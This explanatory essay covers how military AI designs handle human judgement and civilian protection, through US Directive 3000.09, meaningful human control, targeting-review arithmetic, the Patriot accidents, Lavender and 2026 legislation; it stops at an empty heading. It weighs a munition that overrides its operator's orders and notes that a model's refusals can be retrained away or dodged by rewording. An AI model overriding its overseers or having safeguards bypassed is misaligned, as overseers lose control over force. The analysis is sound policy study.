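# Restraint and disregard for human judgement in the design of military AI

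## What restraint and disregard mean in a military AI system

Military AI is software that armed forces use to find targets, guide weapons, plan operations, analyse intelligence and run much of the work that supports the fighting. The people who commission and build a system decide through its design, sometimes without discussing these choices, how far it will defer to human decisions and how far it will hold back when civilians are in danger. A design shows restraint if it makes the system hold back from force because no person has approved the attack or because the attack would harm civilians. A design shows disregard if it gives no weight to human reasoning, to civilian life, or to both.

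In a military AI system, "restraint" and "disregard" describe how the system is engineered. A munition that flies into a house has no contempt for the family inside. Either its designers gave it no sensor that could detect a family and no rule that would make a family's presence affect the strike, or they supplied both and an officer switched them off.

Governments have argued over such choices for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In November 2026 its 128 parties failed to authorise negotiations on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons, because the United States, Russia and others objected. They gave an expert group two more years to draft a text but left its legal force open, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).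 Governments also still disagree about some of the terms, and the same drone can have different names in Geneva and in Washington.

### Weapons, targeting software and language models

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Such weapons are not new. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* classes Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that hunts radar transmitters, as arguably autonomous under that definition. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships,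 generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It also warns that these limits on place and target are loosening.

Claims about newer weapons are harder to settle, partly because an observer who sees only the strike cannot tell whether a person chose the target. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes that the drone acted autonomously. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, "autonomous". *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that no one has fielded a drone that does the whole job alone and that the V2U comes closest. A few pages later, however, it says that Russia has fielded fully autonomous systems.

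A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans, which a person then approves or rejects. One example is the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for intelligence and targeting. The Pentagon made it a formal programme in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapons. The military can therefore adopt such software without the reviews that a new missile must pass.

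CSIS objects to that boundary. A single drone strike in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage. Software that takes over their work chooses targets as well as flying the drone, so the paper proposes counting it as a weapon system once it can select and engage targets by itself. The argument is persuasive for software that commands munitions directly. It is less persuasive for software further removed from the strike, because the paper would also cover any software agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which might include a program that only sorts intelligence reports.

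Whether a general language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, counts as decision support or as part of an autonomous weapon depends on how an armed force uses it. Developers train these models on large amounts of text to handle almost any request, so the same model can summarise a report, draft a plan or write code. A model that ranks targets for an officer to approve is decision support, but if its output launches a munition with nobody in between, it is part of an autonomous weapon. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over this and other possible uses in February 2026. Defence contractors are also promoting "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out several steps in a row. According to Just Security, it is unclear where that would fit in current US definitions.

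### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the chain of steps from finding a target to striking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, gives a pistol as the simplest case, since it fires only when someone pulls the trigger. A fire-and-forget missile also has a human in the loop, because a person picks the target and the missile only steers itself there. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can halt it, as a driver using cruise control can brake. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation, as with a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area.

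The difference between a human on the loop and a human out of the loop is one of degree. A commander who can switch the sentry gun off is hardly supervising each shot. The ability to stop a system allows restraint only if the person has time to use it. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome also permit human control, but *Warfare* points out that a person's ability to monitor and react falls far short of the machine's.

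It can also be unclear whether a human is in the loop. US policy calls a weapon with a human in the loop "semi-autonomous" and allows it to attack a specific group of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for them one at a time, it is doubtful that a person selected what they hit. The chair of the expert group in Geneva drew a similar line in September 2026, in a session whose transcript the United Nations has published. The chair's distinction was that humans choose the target if the attackers themselves identified the formation, but not if the system determines which objects within a category to strike.

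The chair also explained that the group's description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for. The Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril markets with an operator "on the loop", would probably count as autonomous under that description because it can carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, however, an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security interprets the Pentagon's definition as depending on both what a weapon can do and what it is authorised to do. Under that interpretation, a rule requiring an operator's approval is enough to make the weapon semi-autonomous.

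### The rules for attacks, and an example

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to all means and methods of warfare, including AI, as the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* confirm. Three of its duties carry most of the weight here:

- Distinction: attack only military targets, never civilians or civilian objects such as homes.
- Proportionality: do not attack even a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
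- Precautions: take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, such as checking the target, choosing a smaller weapon or a quieter hour, giving a warning, and calling the attack off if the picture changes.

The law also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Ordering that there be no survivors, which lawyers call denying quarter, is a crime.

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose an armed force launches one to destroy an air-defence radar beside an apartment block where families are living. The munition homes in on radar transmissions. As it begins its dive, a member of the radar crew steps into the open and raises a white cloth.

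Distinction looks easy in this case because a military radar is a military target by its nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why this lowers the risk that the target will lose its military character before the weapon strikes. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning, by contrast, may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon strikes it in the afternoon.

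The apartment block makes the attack difficult. Proportionality requires someone to compare the value of destroying this radar with the danger to the residents, and the two have no common measure. If the radar guards the only route for a rescue flight, destroying it may be worth a great deal. If a second radar covers the same sky, destroying it may be worth very little. The defenders should not have put the radar there, but the attacker's duties still apply. Precautions might mean waiting until the radar moves or using a weapon with a smaller blast. The cloth matters because a soldier who is genuinely surrendering is not a lawful target, even though the radar still is. A seeker that responds only to radio emissions cannot detect the residents or the soldier.

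### Three senses of "human judgement"

A demand for human judgement over weapons can refer to the operator's decision about whether to attack, with what, where and when. The operator is the armed force, commander or crew that fields and uses the system. US policy is mainly concerned with this decision. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service stresses that this does not mean manual control of the weapon. Someone who sets a munition's search area and launch time has exercised judgement in this sense, even if no one touches the controls again. Many states and campaigners want the stricter standard of meaningful human control, under which people must understand, direct and be able to stop each use of force.

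Judgement can also mean the weighing that the law requires: whether the harm to the families would be excessive, whether a further check is feasible, whether the figure by the radar is surrendering. An operator can decide without doing any of this, as a crew member may when approving forty recommended targets in a few minutes. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) reports that supporters of a new treaty argue that the core principles date from a time when only humans made judgements of distinction, proportionality and precaution. It adds that states agree that the law applies to autonomous weapons but disagree about how. The practical difficulty for a designer is that a count of people in a camera image can inform the weighing but cannot replace it.

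The people facing the weapon also reason about what to do, and may decide to surrender, obey a warning, switch the radar off or offer terms. Human soldiers can respond to such acts, though imperfectly. Targets cannot surrender to a weapon that has no means of detecting surrender, even when its operator has deliberated carefully. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be aimed at people without seriously endangering civilians, the wounded and those surrendering. Recognising a genuine surrender is also difficult, because if any white cloth stopped the munition, radar crews could use one to avoid attack without surrendering.

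### Two separate axes

A designer can build in respect for the operator's judgement without protection for civilians, or the reverse, as four versions of the radar-hunting munition show.

| | Protects civilians | Gives civilians no weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Defers to the operator** | Detects people near the radar, warns the crew, suggests waiting, and attacks only if a person then orders it | Shows live video and waits for approval, but has no software that looks for civilians |
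| **Does not defer to the operator** | Breaks off when it detects civilians within reach of the blast, whatever the crew orders | Dives on any radar that transmits in its area, with no camera and no link to the crew |

The obedient version at the top right is easy to overlook because it has a human in the loop throughout. If its commander approves a strike on the apartment block itself, it will fly into it. The only protection is the commander's character, training and information, because the machine does not resist a bad order.

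The protective version that overrides its operator may save the residents from a reckless commander. But it may also mistake soldiers for civilians and spare a radar that is guiding missiles at a rescue aircraft, and nobody on the crew can correct the error. An ethical governor, a software module that vetoes any proposed use of force that breaks encoded rules, takes this form if the operator cannot overrule it. The warning version lets the operator correct such errors, but it stops protecting the residents as soon as the operator insists on attacking.

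Even the version with neither property leaves some room for human judgement, because a person chose where and when to launch it. It might harm no civilians over open sea with only warships nearby, but beside the apartment block the residents would be safe only by luck. ICRC policy also treats the setting as important. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that it recommends limits on the duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's use, and would confine such weapons to places without civilians.

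A surrendering soldier is not a civilian, so a munition could score perfectly on both axes and still kill the person with the cloth, unless its designers or crew had provided for that case separately.

### Where a constraint can sit, and who can remove it

Designers and armed forces can place a constraint in the machine, on the people around it, or in the paperwork. These options differ most in how easily the operator can remove the constraint.

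| Place | Example on the munition | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware limits | A small warhead, or fuel for only one hour | The armed force, given a workshop and time; a crew in the field, seldom |
| Software vetoes | Code that aborts the dive when the camera detects people | A commander, if the veto is a setting; otherwise whoever holds the code and the access keys |
| Model training | A language model that declines to list homes as targets | Whoever can retrain the model; a user may get round it by rewording the request |
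| Operator's interface | A screen that shows the apartment block and asks for a second confirmation | The armed force, by changing the display; a crew, in effect, by clicking through |
| Military rules | An order that an officer must approve each dive | The command that issued the order; a crew can break it but not repeal it |
| Contracts | A term that forbids attacks without human approval | The two parties by agreement; the state, by ending the contract and buying elsewhere |

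Rules are the easiest of these to change. The approval step on the Altius appears to rest partly on operating procedure, which an armed force could drop overnight without changing any code. Under US policy, senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", provided that Congress is notified.

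A confirmation screen can stop working as a safeguard without anyone deciding to weaken it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads operators to confirm strikes by reflex, and the record will still show that a human approved every strike.

Who can remove a trained model's refusals depends on where the model runs. An armed force that has its own copy and the means to retrain it can train a refusal away. If the company that built the model runs it on its own servers, the company keeps that power and could also change or withdraw the system during a war. CSIS argues that the government should own the software that directs drone forces, partly to insulate it from chief executives' decisions.

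A usage restriction, a contract term that forbids certain uses, legally binds the operator whether or not the software can enforce it. The US government moved against such terms in June 2026 with a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), it calls for contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) interprets the memorandum as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use of their products. The Small Wars Journal summary describes a narrower policy, with termination for a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy and waivers of up to a year. Under either interpretation, a contract is a weak way to impose a constraint that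 the US government does not want, so a company that cares about one has more reason to build it into the model or the hardware before delivery.

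## What human judgement over the use of force requires of a design

The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, January 2023 version). Other governments and campaigners prefer different wording, and the differences affect which weapons an armed force may buy.

### The American standard

The directive requires designers to allow for human judgement. Whether anyone exercises that judgement depends on training, doctrine and orders, which the armed services must also supply. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also points out, the directive does not define "appropriate". There is a reasonable case for leaving the term open, since a warship under missile attack and a drone searching a town call for different amounts of human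 involvement, and one fixed level would suit neither. But without a definition, an official can approve almost any level, and a critic cannot use the text to prove the official wrong.

Other clauses are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or prompt the operator for further input. Its controls must show trained operators which actions they perform and which the system will perform, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

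For the radar-hunting munition beside the apartment block, these clauses imply a search area, a time limit, a safe way to end the flight when time runs out, and a launch screen that shows the crew what the seeker will treat as a target. They do not imply a camera or a radio link. The directive defines an "operator-supervised" weapon, which a crew can halt before the damage becomes unacceptable, but only as one kind of autonomous weapon among others. A munition that nobody can recall after launch can therefore meet the design standard.

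Testing must be realistic and include opponents who adapt. For this munition, testers might place a decoy transmitter on a clinic roof. They must look for unexpected behaviour and, if the weapon uses AI, confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Software changes require new tests to show that safety features still work. The directive's definition of failure covers human error, confusing controls, jamming and decoys. It defines minimising failure as reaching an acceptable level of risk while still achieving the mission.

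Three officials must approve a system at each of the two senior reviews, one before development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. At the first review, they check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. By the second, the developers must have demonstrated that the controls, training and doctrine work, and lawyers must have completed their review.

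The first review covers the families in the apartment block by requiring that the design and the plan for its use account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". Commander's intent is a weak standard if the commander cares little about the families. The legal review is a separate check, since lawyers must assess whether the weapon is consistent with the law of war regardless of what the commander wants.

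An approval covers only what the officials examined. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. A munition approved for finding and attacking ships' radars in open water would need another review before it could be used in a city.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons skip the senior review, though they must still meet the design and testing rules:

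- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and fire only at equipment
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again firing only at equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The whole directive also excludes mines, cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms, as well as decision-support software.

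The first exemption covers more than its wording suggests. "Semi-autonomous" includes fire-and-forget munitions whose crews rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a crew sends the radar-hunting munition into a wide area to attack any radar of a certain model, it is an autonomous weapon, because the directive does not accept a type of target as a "specific target group". The same munition can count as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review if the armed force intends it only for strikes on a single known radar, with a tight search area. A tight search area reduces the risk of hitting the wrong radar, but it does not protect the families who live next to the right one.

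The deputy secretary's waiver for urgent military need covers only the senior review, not the testing rules or the armed services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews. A munition fielded under a waiver should still have passed its tests, but the senior officials will not have verified that it did. Under Section 1061 of the 2026 defence authorization act, the Pentagon's report to Congress on a waiver must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

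### Meaningful human control and the allied wordings

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes divided it into four elements in a 2016 briefing paper for the group. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the surroundings. A person must be able to judge and intervene in time. Someone must be accountable for the result.

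This standard applies to each attack, whereas much of the American one applies to the weapon as a product. Its supporters have a good legal reason for this, because proportionality concerns a particular strike in particular circumstances, and a commander who approves a week of strikes in advance has not weighed the harm from any one of them. Meaningful human control over a munition requires either a camera and a link that let the crew follow events, or a setting in which nothing important can change between launch and impact. Open sea may be such a setting, but a street with an apartment block is not.

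In a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre looked at how armed forces have actually used weapons and warned against demanding a kind of control that people have never had over ordinary ones. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, and may never see where it lands. Campaigners can answer that a shell does not select its own target. That answer is strong when the weapon at issue searches a wide area for hours, but weaker when it is a munition that flies for two minutes towards a radar the crew has already found.

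Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The policy accepts either real-time supervision or control through limits set in advance. "Involvement" is the loosest of the terms in use, since it covers even a person who enters the boundaries of a search area. In practice the British standard, like the American one, depends on how strict the reviewing officials are.

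NATO's 2021 AI strategy covers every military use of AI, including decision-support software. It calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The last requirement closely resembles one of the Pentagon's AI principles of February 2020, which Directive 3000.09 incorporates. This requirement helps against malfunctions but is less useful to the soldier with the white cloth, because a munition that dives on a transmitting radar and kills him is behaving as its designers intended.

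### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to work out what "control" means here. They adapted two conditions for machines from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

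The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. An engineer can test for this by changing one morally important fact and checking whether the behaviour changes. For example, the test could compare how an anti-radar munition behaves when the radar is beside an empty building and when it is beside an occupied one. If the munition dives in the same way both times, it does not track the reason for holding back in the second case.

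The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. No one in a crew that received an unexplained software update the night before can be that person. A programmer who understood the update but did not know that anyone would use it near housing is also a poor candidate.

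On this account, having a person press the button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. An officer who approves strikes by reflex does not improve tracking. The protective munition that breaks off when it detects civilians, regardless of its crew's orders, may track the relevant reasons well. Many campaigners would be uncomfortable with that conclusion because they want a person to be able to intervene. The two conditions also do not settle whose reasons should prevail when a designer wants to spare the building and a commander wants the radar destroyed.

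The standards give different verdicts on two of the munitions described earlier.

| Standard | No camera and no link to the crew | Shows video and waits for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Possible if it passes senior review, though the risk to residents counts against it | Acceptable as semi-autonomous, with no senior review |
| Meaningful human control | Fails beside housing, since nobody can see a change or stop the attack | Passes only if the crew has the time and information to judge |
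| British policy | Possible if officials accept limits on time and area as enough involvement | Passes |
| NATO strategy | Doubtful, unless the munition can shut itself down when it malfunctions | Passes if the crew can also disengage it |
| Tracking and tracing | Fails tracking, since residents make no difference to its behaviour | Depends on whether the crew notices the residents and understands the weapon |

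### Five conditions that an engineer can test

Engineers can test whether an operator has the time, information and competence to judge a use of force, the authority to refuse it and a working way to abort it. These five conditions are narrower than "appropriate" or "meaningful" human judgement, which nobody can test for.

A specification should set a minimum time between the moment a person sees a proposed target and the last moment at which a refusal can still stop the attack. This minimum should be based on how long a proper check takes. If checking the map for nearby homes takes four minutes, a system that allows only one minute makes that check impossible. Directive 3000.09 sets no such minimum.

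Reviewers also need information that could prove the recommendation wrong. For the radar, that includes the age of the last image, the source of the coordinates, the buildings within reach of the blast, and any report that conflicts with the software's conclusion. A screen that shows only a picture of a radar and a score of 94% gives the reviewer little basis for rejecting the recommendation. The score may even mislead the reviewer, because it may measure only the software's confidence that the object is a radar, without accounting for whether anyone lives nearby.

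A competent operator knows how the system goes wrong as well as how to use it. Operators who train only on correct recommendations learn that agreeing is always right. Better training includes false recommendations, some of them for targets that look convincing, and measures how many the trainees reject.

An officer's authority to refuse a target depends on the organisation as much as on the software. A daily quota of approved targets reduces that authority. Designers can also weaken it, for example by requiring a written explanation for every refusal but only a click for every approval. They also decide what happens when nobody answers. If the munition attacks after thirty seconds without a reply, the crew has only a veto, which it loses if it is distracted. Requiring approval before an attack protects residents when the crew doesn't respond.

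An abort has to work in the seconds available. Suppose the munition's dive lasts 15 seconds and it needs the last four to pull away safely. The video reaches the crew one second late, the operator takes six seconds to recognise the white cloth and decide, and the command takes another second to arrive. The soldier must then raise the cloth within the first three seconds of the dive. If he raises it later, the abort cannot save him, even though the button is still on the operator's screen. A shallower dive or a faster link would give him more time, and jamming could leave him none.

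If one of these conditions is not met, the others can be worthless. An expert with full authority and ten minutes to decide will still approve a strike on a school if every record on the screen labels it a barracks.

### The arithmetic of review

Software can produce recommendations faster than an armed force can train people to check them. A headquarters with 20 officers, each working one 12-hour shift a day, has 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes, of their time each day. If the software nominates 1,000 targets a day and one officer checks each, every target gets 14.4 minutes. With 10,000 nominations, each gets about 86 seconds. These figures assume that the officers spend their whole shift checking targets, with no time for meals, briefings or discussion of hard cases.

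Now suppose that 10% of the 1,000 nominations are wrong and that reviewers catch half of the errors. Of the 100 wrong targets, 50 pass. If the officers also approve all 900 correct ones, one approved target in nineteen is wrong.

At 10,000 nominations, the same rates would let 500 wrong targets through. But reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of the errors, because they would have a tenth of the time for each check. If they caught only one error in five, 800 wrong targets would pass. Ten times as many nominations would then lead to sixteen times as many missed errors, with no change in the quality of the software.

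A second reviewer helps less than it seems. If the second officer independently catches half of what the first missed, the 50 errors fall to 25, but the same 20 people now do twice as many checks, which leaves only 7.2 minutes for each. The checks are also not independent if both officers look at the same old photograph. To keep the quality of review constant, a headquarters has to either add reviewers as nominations grow or limit the nominations. Few buyers of targeting software are likely to welcome a limit, since speed is a large part of what they are paying for.

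### Patriot in 2003

Two accidents during the invasion of Iraq show how these conditions can fail with trained crews. On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen aboard. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew believed they were its target and had about a minute to decide.

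The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several causes. The criteria for classifying such missiles were broader than the known Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, which limited what the crew knew about nearby air traffic. Training had concentrated on recognising threats and had not covered false alarms enough. The crew made the final decision, but they had poor information and little reason to doubt the machine.

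The second accident happened on 2 April, when Patriot equipment tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, without ordering anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers became ready. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The directive's later rules on controls are meant to prevent this kind of mismatch between what a person orders and what the system does.

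The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach made sense for a heavy missile attack. In Iraq in 2003, friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a small rate of false alarms was dangerous. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

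A supervised system of this kind, defending a crewed base against missiles, would probably be exempt from senior review under Directive 3000.09 today. The exemption is sensible because people on the base may die if the weapon is slow to fire. But the Patriot cases are a reason not to assume that defensive weapons are safe.

### Who trusts the machine

Automation bias predates modern AI and affects some people more than others. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI system and how they described the adviser.

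People with the least knowledge and experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little more were the most prone to rely on it too heavily, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and people's self-confidence also affected whether they changed their answers.

The pattern gives armed forces reason to doubt that a short introductory course would solve the problem, because excessive trust appeared among people who knew a little about AI. It does not prove that such a course would cause harm, since the researchers did not assign knowledge of AI at random and people with a little of it may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public at a screen, with no enemy, commander or fatigue. Professional crews might do better because of their training or worse because of the pressure, and the Patriot cases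 give some reason to fear they would do worse.

### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed public allegations about large-scale review of AI recommendations concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war.

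The sources said the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found the system about 90% accurate, and then approved wide use of its lists. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Sources also said the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant.

The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the legal conditions for an attack. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

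Outsiders cannot settle this from public evidence. The sources are anonymous, though there are six of them and they agree on much. The army has the records that could confirm or refute what they say, but it has an obvious interest in the answer. Parts of the two accounts could also both be true, since an army's rules can require independent examination while officers under pressure do something much quicker.

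If the sources are right, an error rate of 10% across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, although the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. At 20 seconds each, the 20 officers in the earlier example could clear 43,200 names in a day, which is more than the entire list. Checking whether the target is male could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male teacher who had inherited a militant's phone. Judged by the five conditions, the reported process gave the human in the loop almost no time and the wrong information.

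### The 2026 Iran war and the Minab school

The United States used AI in its targeting when it went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Post reported in March that the Maven Smart System, working with Anthropic's Claude, had proposed hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data, and said humans would always decide what to shoot.

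Cooper's assurance and the Post's account are compatible. Neither includes how many people checked each target, how long they took or how many recommendations they rejected. These figures would show how much judgement the humans exercised. The pace alone does not prove that reviewers were careless, because planners may have spent months preparing many of the targets before the first strike.

On the war's first day, a strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities said it killed more than 160 people, most of them children. In March, The New York Times reported that a US military inquiry's preliminary findings attributed the strike to a US targeting mistake. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base, and officers had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence.

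Those preliminary findings did not establish that an AI system selected the school, recommended it or failed to flag it. They are therefore no basis for calling the strike an AI error, but they do not rule out that AI handled the faulty data at some stage. This kind of mistake predates AI. A program that ranks targets from an outdated database will pass the error on faster, while one that compares each entry with recent images might have detected the school if somebody had asked for that check.

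### The rules in December 2026

In mid-2026, the White House and Congress both set out to change the American standard. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, or what a new text would change.

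A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried revision. His argument should appeal even to officials with little interest in restraint. Poorly tested weapons may kill American troops. They may also kill civilians in countries that host American bases, and those countries' governments could then close the bases or their airspace. An adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to civilian harm.

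The case for revision is that software changes far faster than a two-stage review by senior officials can follow, and that an annual update would keep the rules closer to the technology. Urgency alone is a weaker reason, because the 2023 text already has a waiver for urgent need. In any new version, readers will learn less from the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" than from the clauses around it. The Pentagon could keep those words and still transform the policy by widening the exemptions, dropping the second review, or deleting the rule that a weapon must break off or get operator input when it cannot attack as intended.

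The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence authorization act for 2027 on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law. It would also spell out requirements that the directive leaves vague. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop, provide a fail-safe for manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The committee also wanted a repository of failures and near misses.

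Senator Mark Kelly promoted part of the draft defense bill as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). But the draft also largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Read literally, the supervision requirement would rule out the munition with no link to its crew, which the 2023 directive can permit. It would also raise a hard question about jamming, since an enemy who cuts the link ends the supervision. A munition that lost contact would then keep to the spirit of the rule only if its fail-safe stopped the attack, for example by diving the munition into an empty field. Testing would be another weak point, because the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to confirm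 that systems work against adaptive enemies, in a year when the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

A House subcommittee took a different approach in May 2026. Section 1513 of its draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to revise Directive 3000.09. It would leave most of the content to the department, calling for "realistic and combat-effective" rules on intervention and override without specifying them. But the new policy would have to cover a wider range of systems than the current directive, including any AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, such as software for developing targets and choosing weapons for them. That would include Lavender as *+972* described it and Maven as the Post described it. The Pentagon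 would also have to report twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them.

The Senate committee's list would define more specifically what human judgement requires in weapons, and as a statute it would bind a defence secretary who could otherwise rewrite the directive. The House text would close the gap in the rules on decision-support systems, where much of the judgement about targets now takes place, but would leave the Pentagon to decide how strict to be. Neither draft, as described, sets a minimum time for reviewing a target or protects an officer who refuses one.

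On 8 December 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that merges the two chambers' bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still a bill on that date, has sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and on standards for autonomous defences against small drones. Negotiators can drop or rewrite provisions from either chamber, so the earlier drafts show what each committee wanted but not what the final act will require on human judgement.

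## How protection of civilians is written into software

Rules on human judgement determine who approves an attack, but not how a program treats civilians when it ranks plans for an officer or when a munition has lost contact with its crew. A designer can set a hard limit on civilian deaths, weigh them against military value, or ignore them.

With a hard limit on civilian deaths, the program estimates how many civilians each plan would kill, discards every plan above the limit, and ranks the rest by military value alone. With a weight, the program subtracts points from a plan's score for each expected death, so a large enough military advantage can outweigh any number of deaths. If a programmer leaves civilians out, their deaths don't affect the ranking, whether the omission was deliberate or due to a lack of data.

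### The same choice under each encoding

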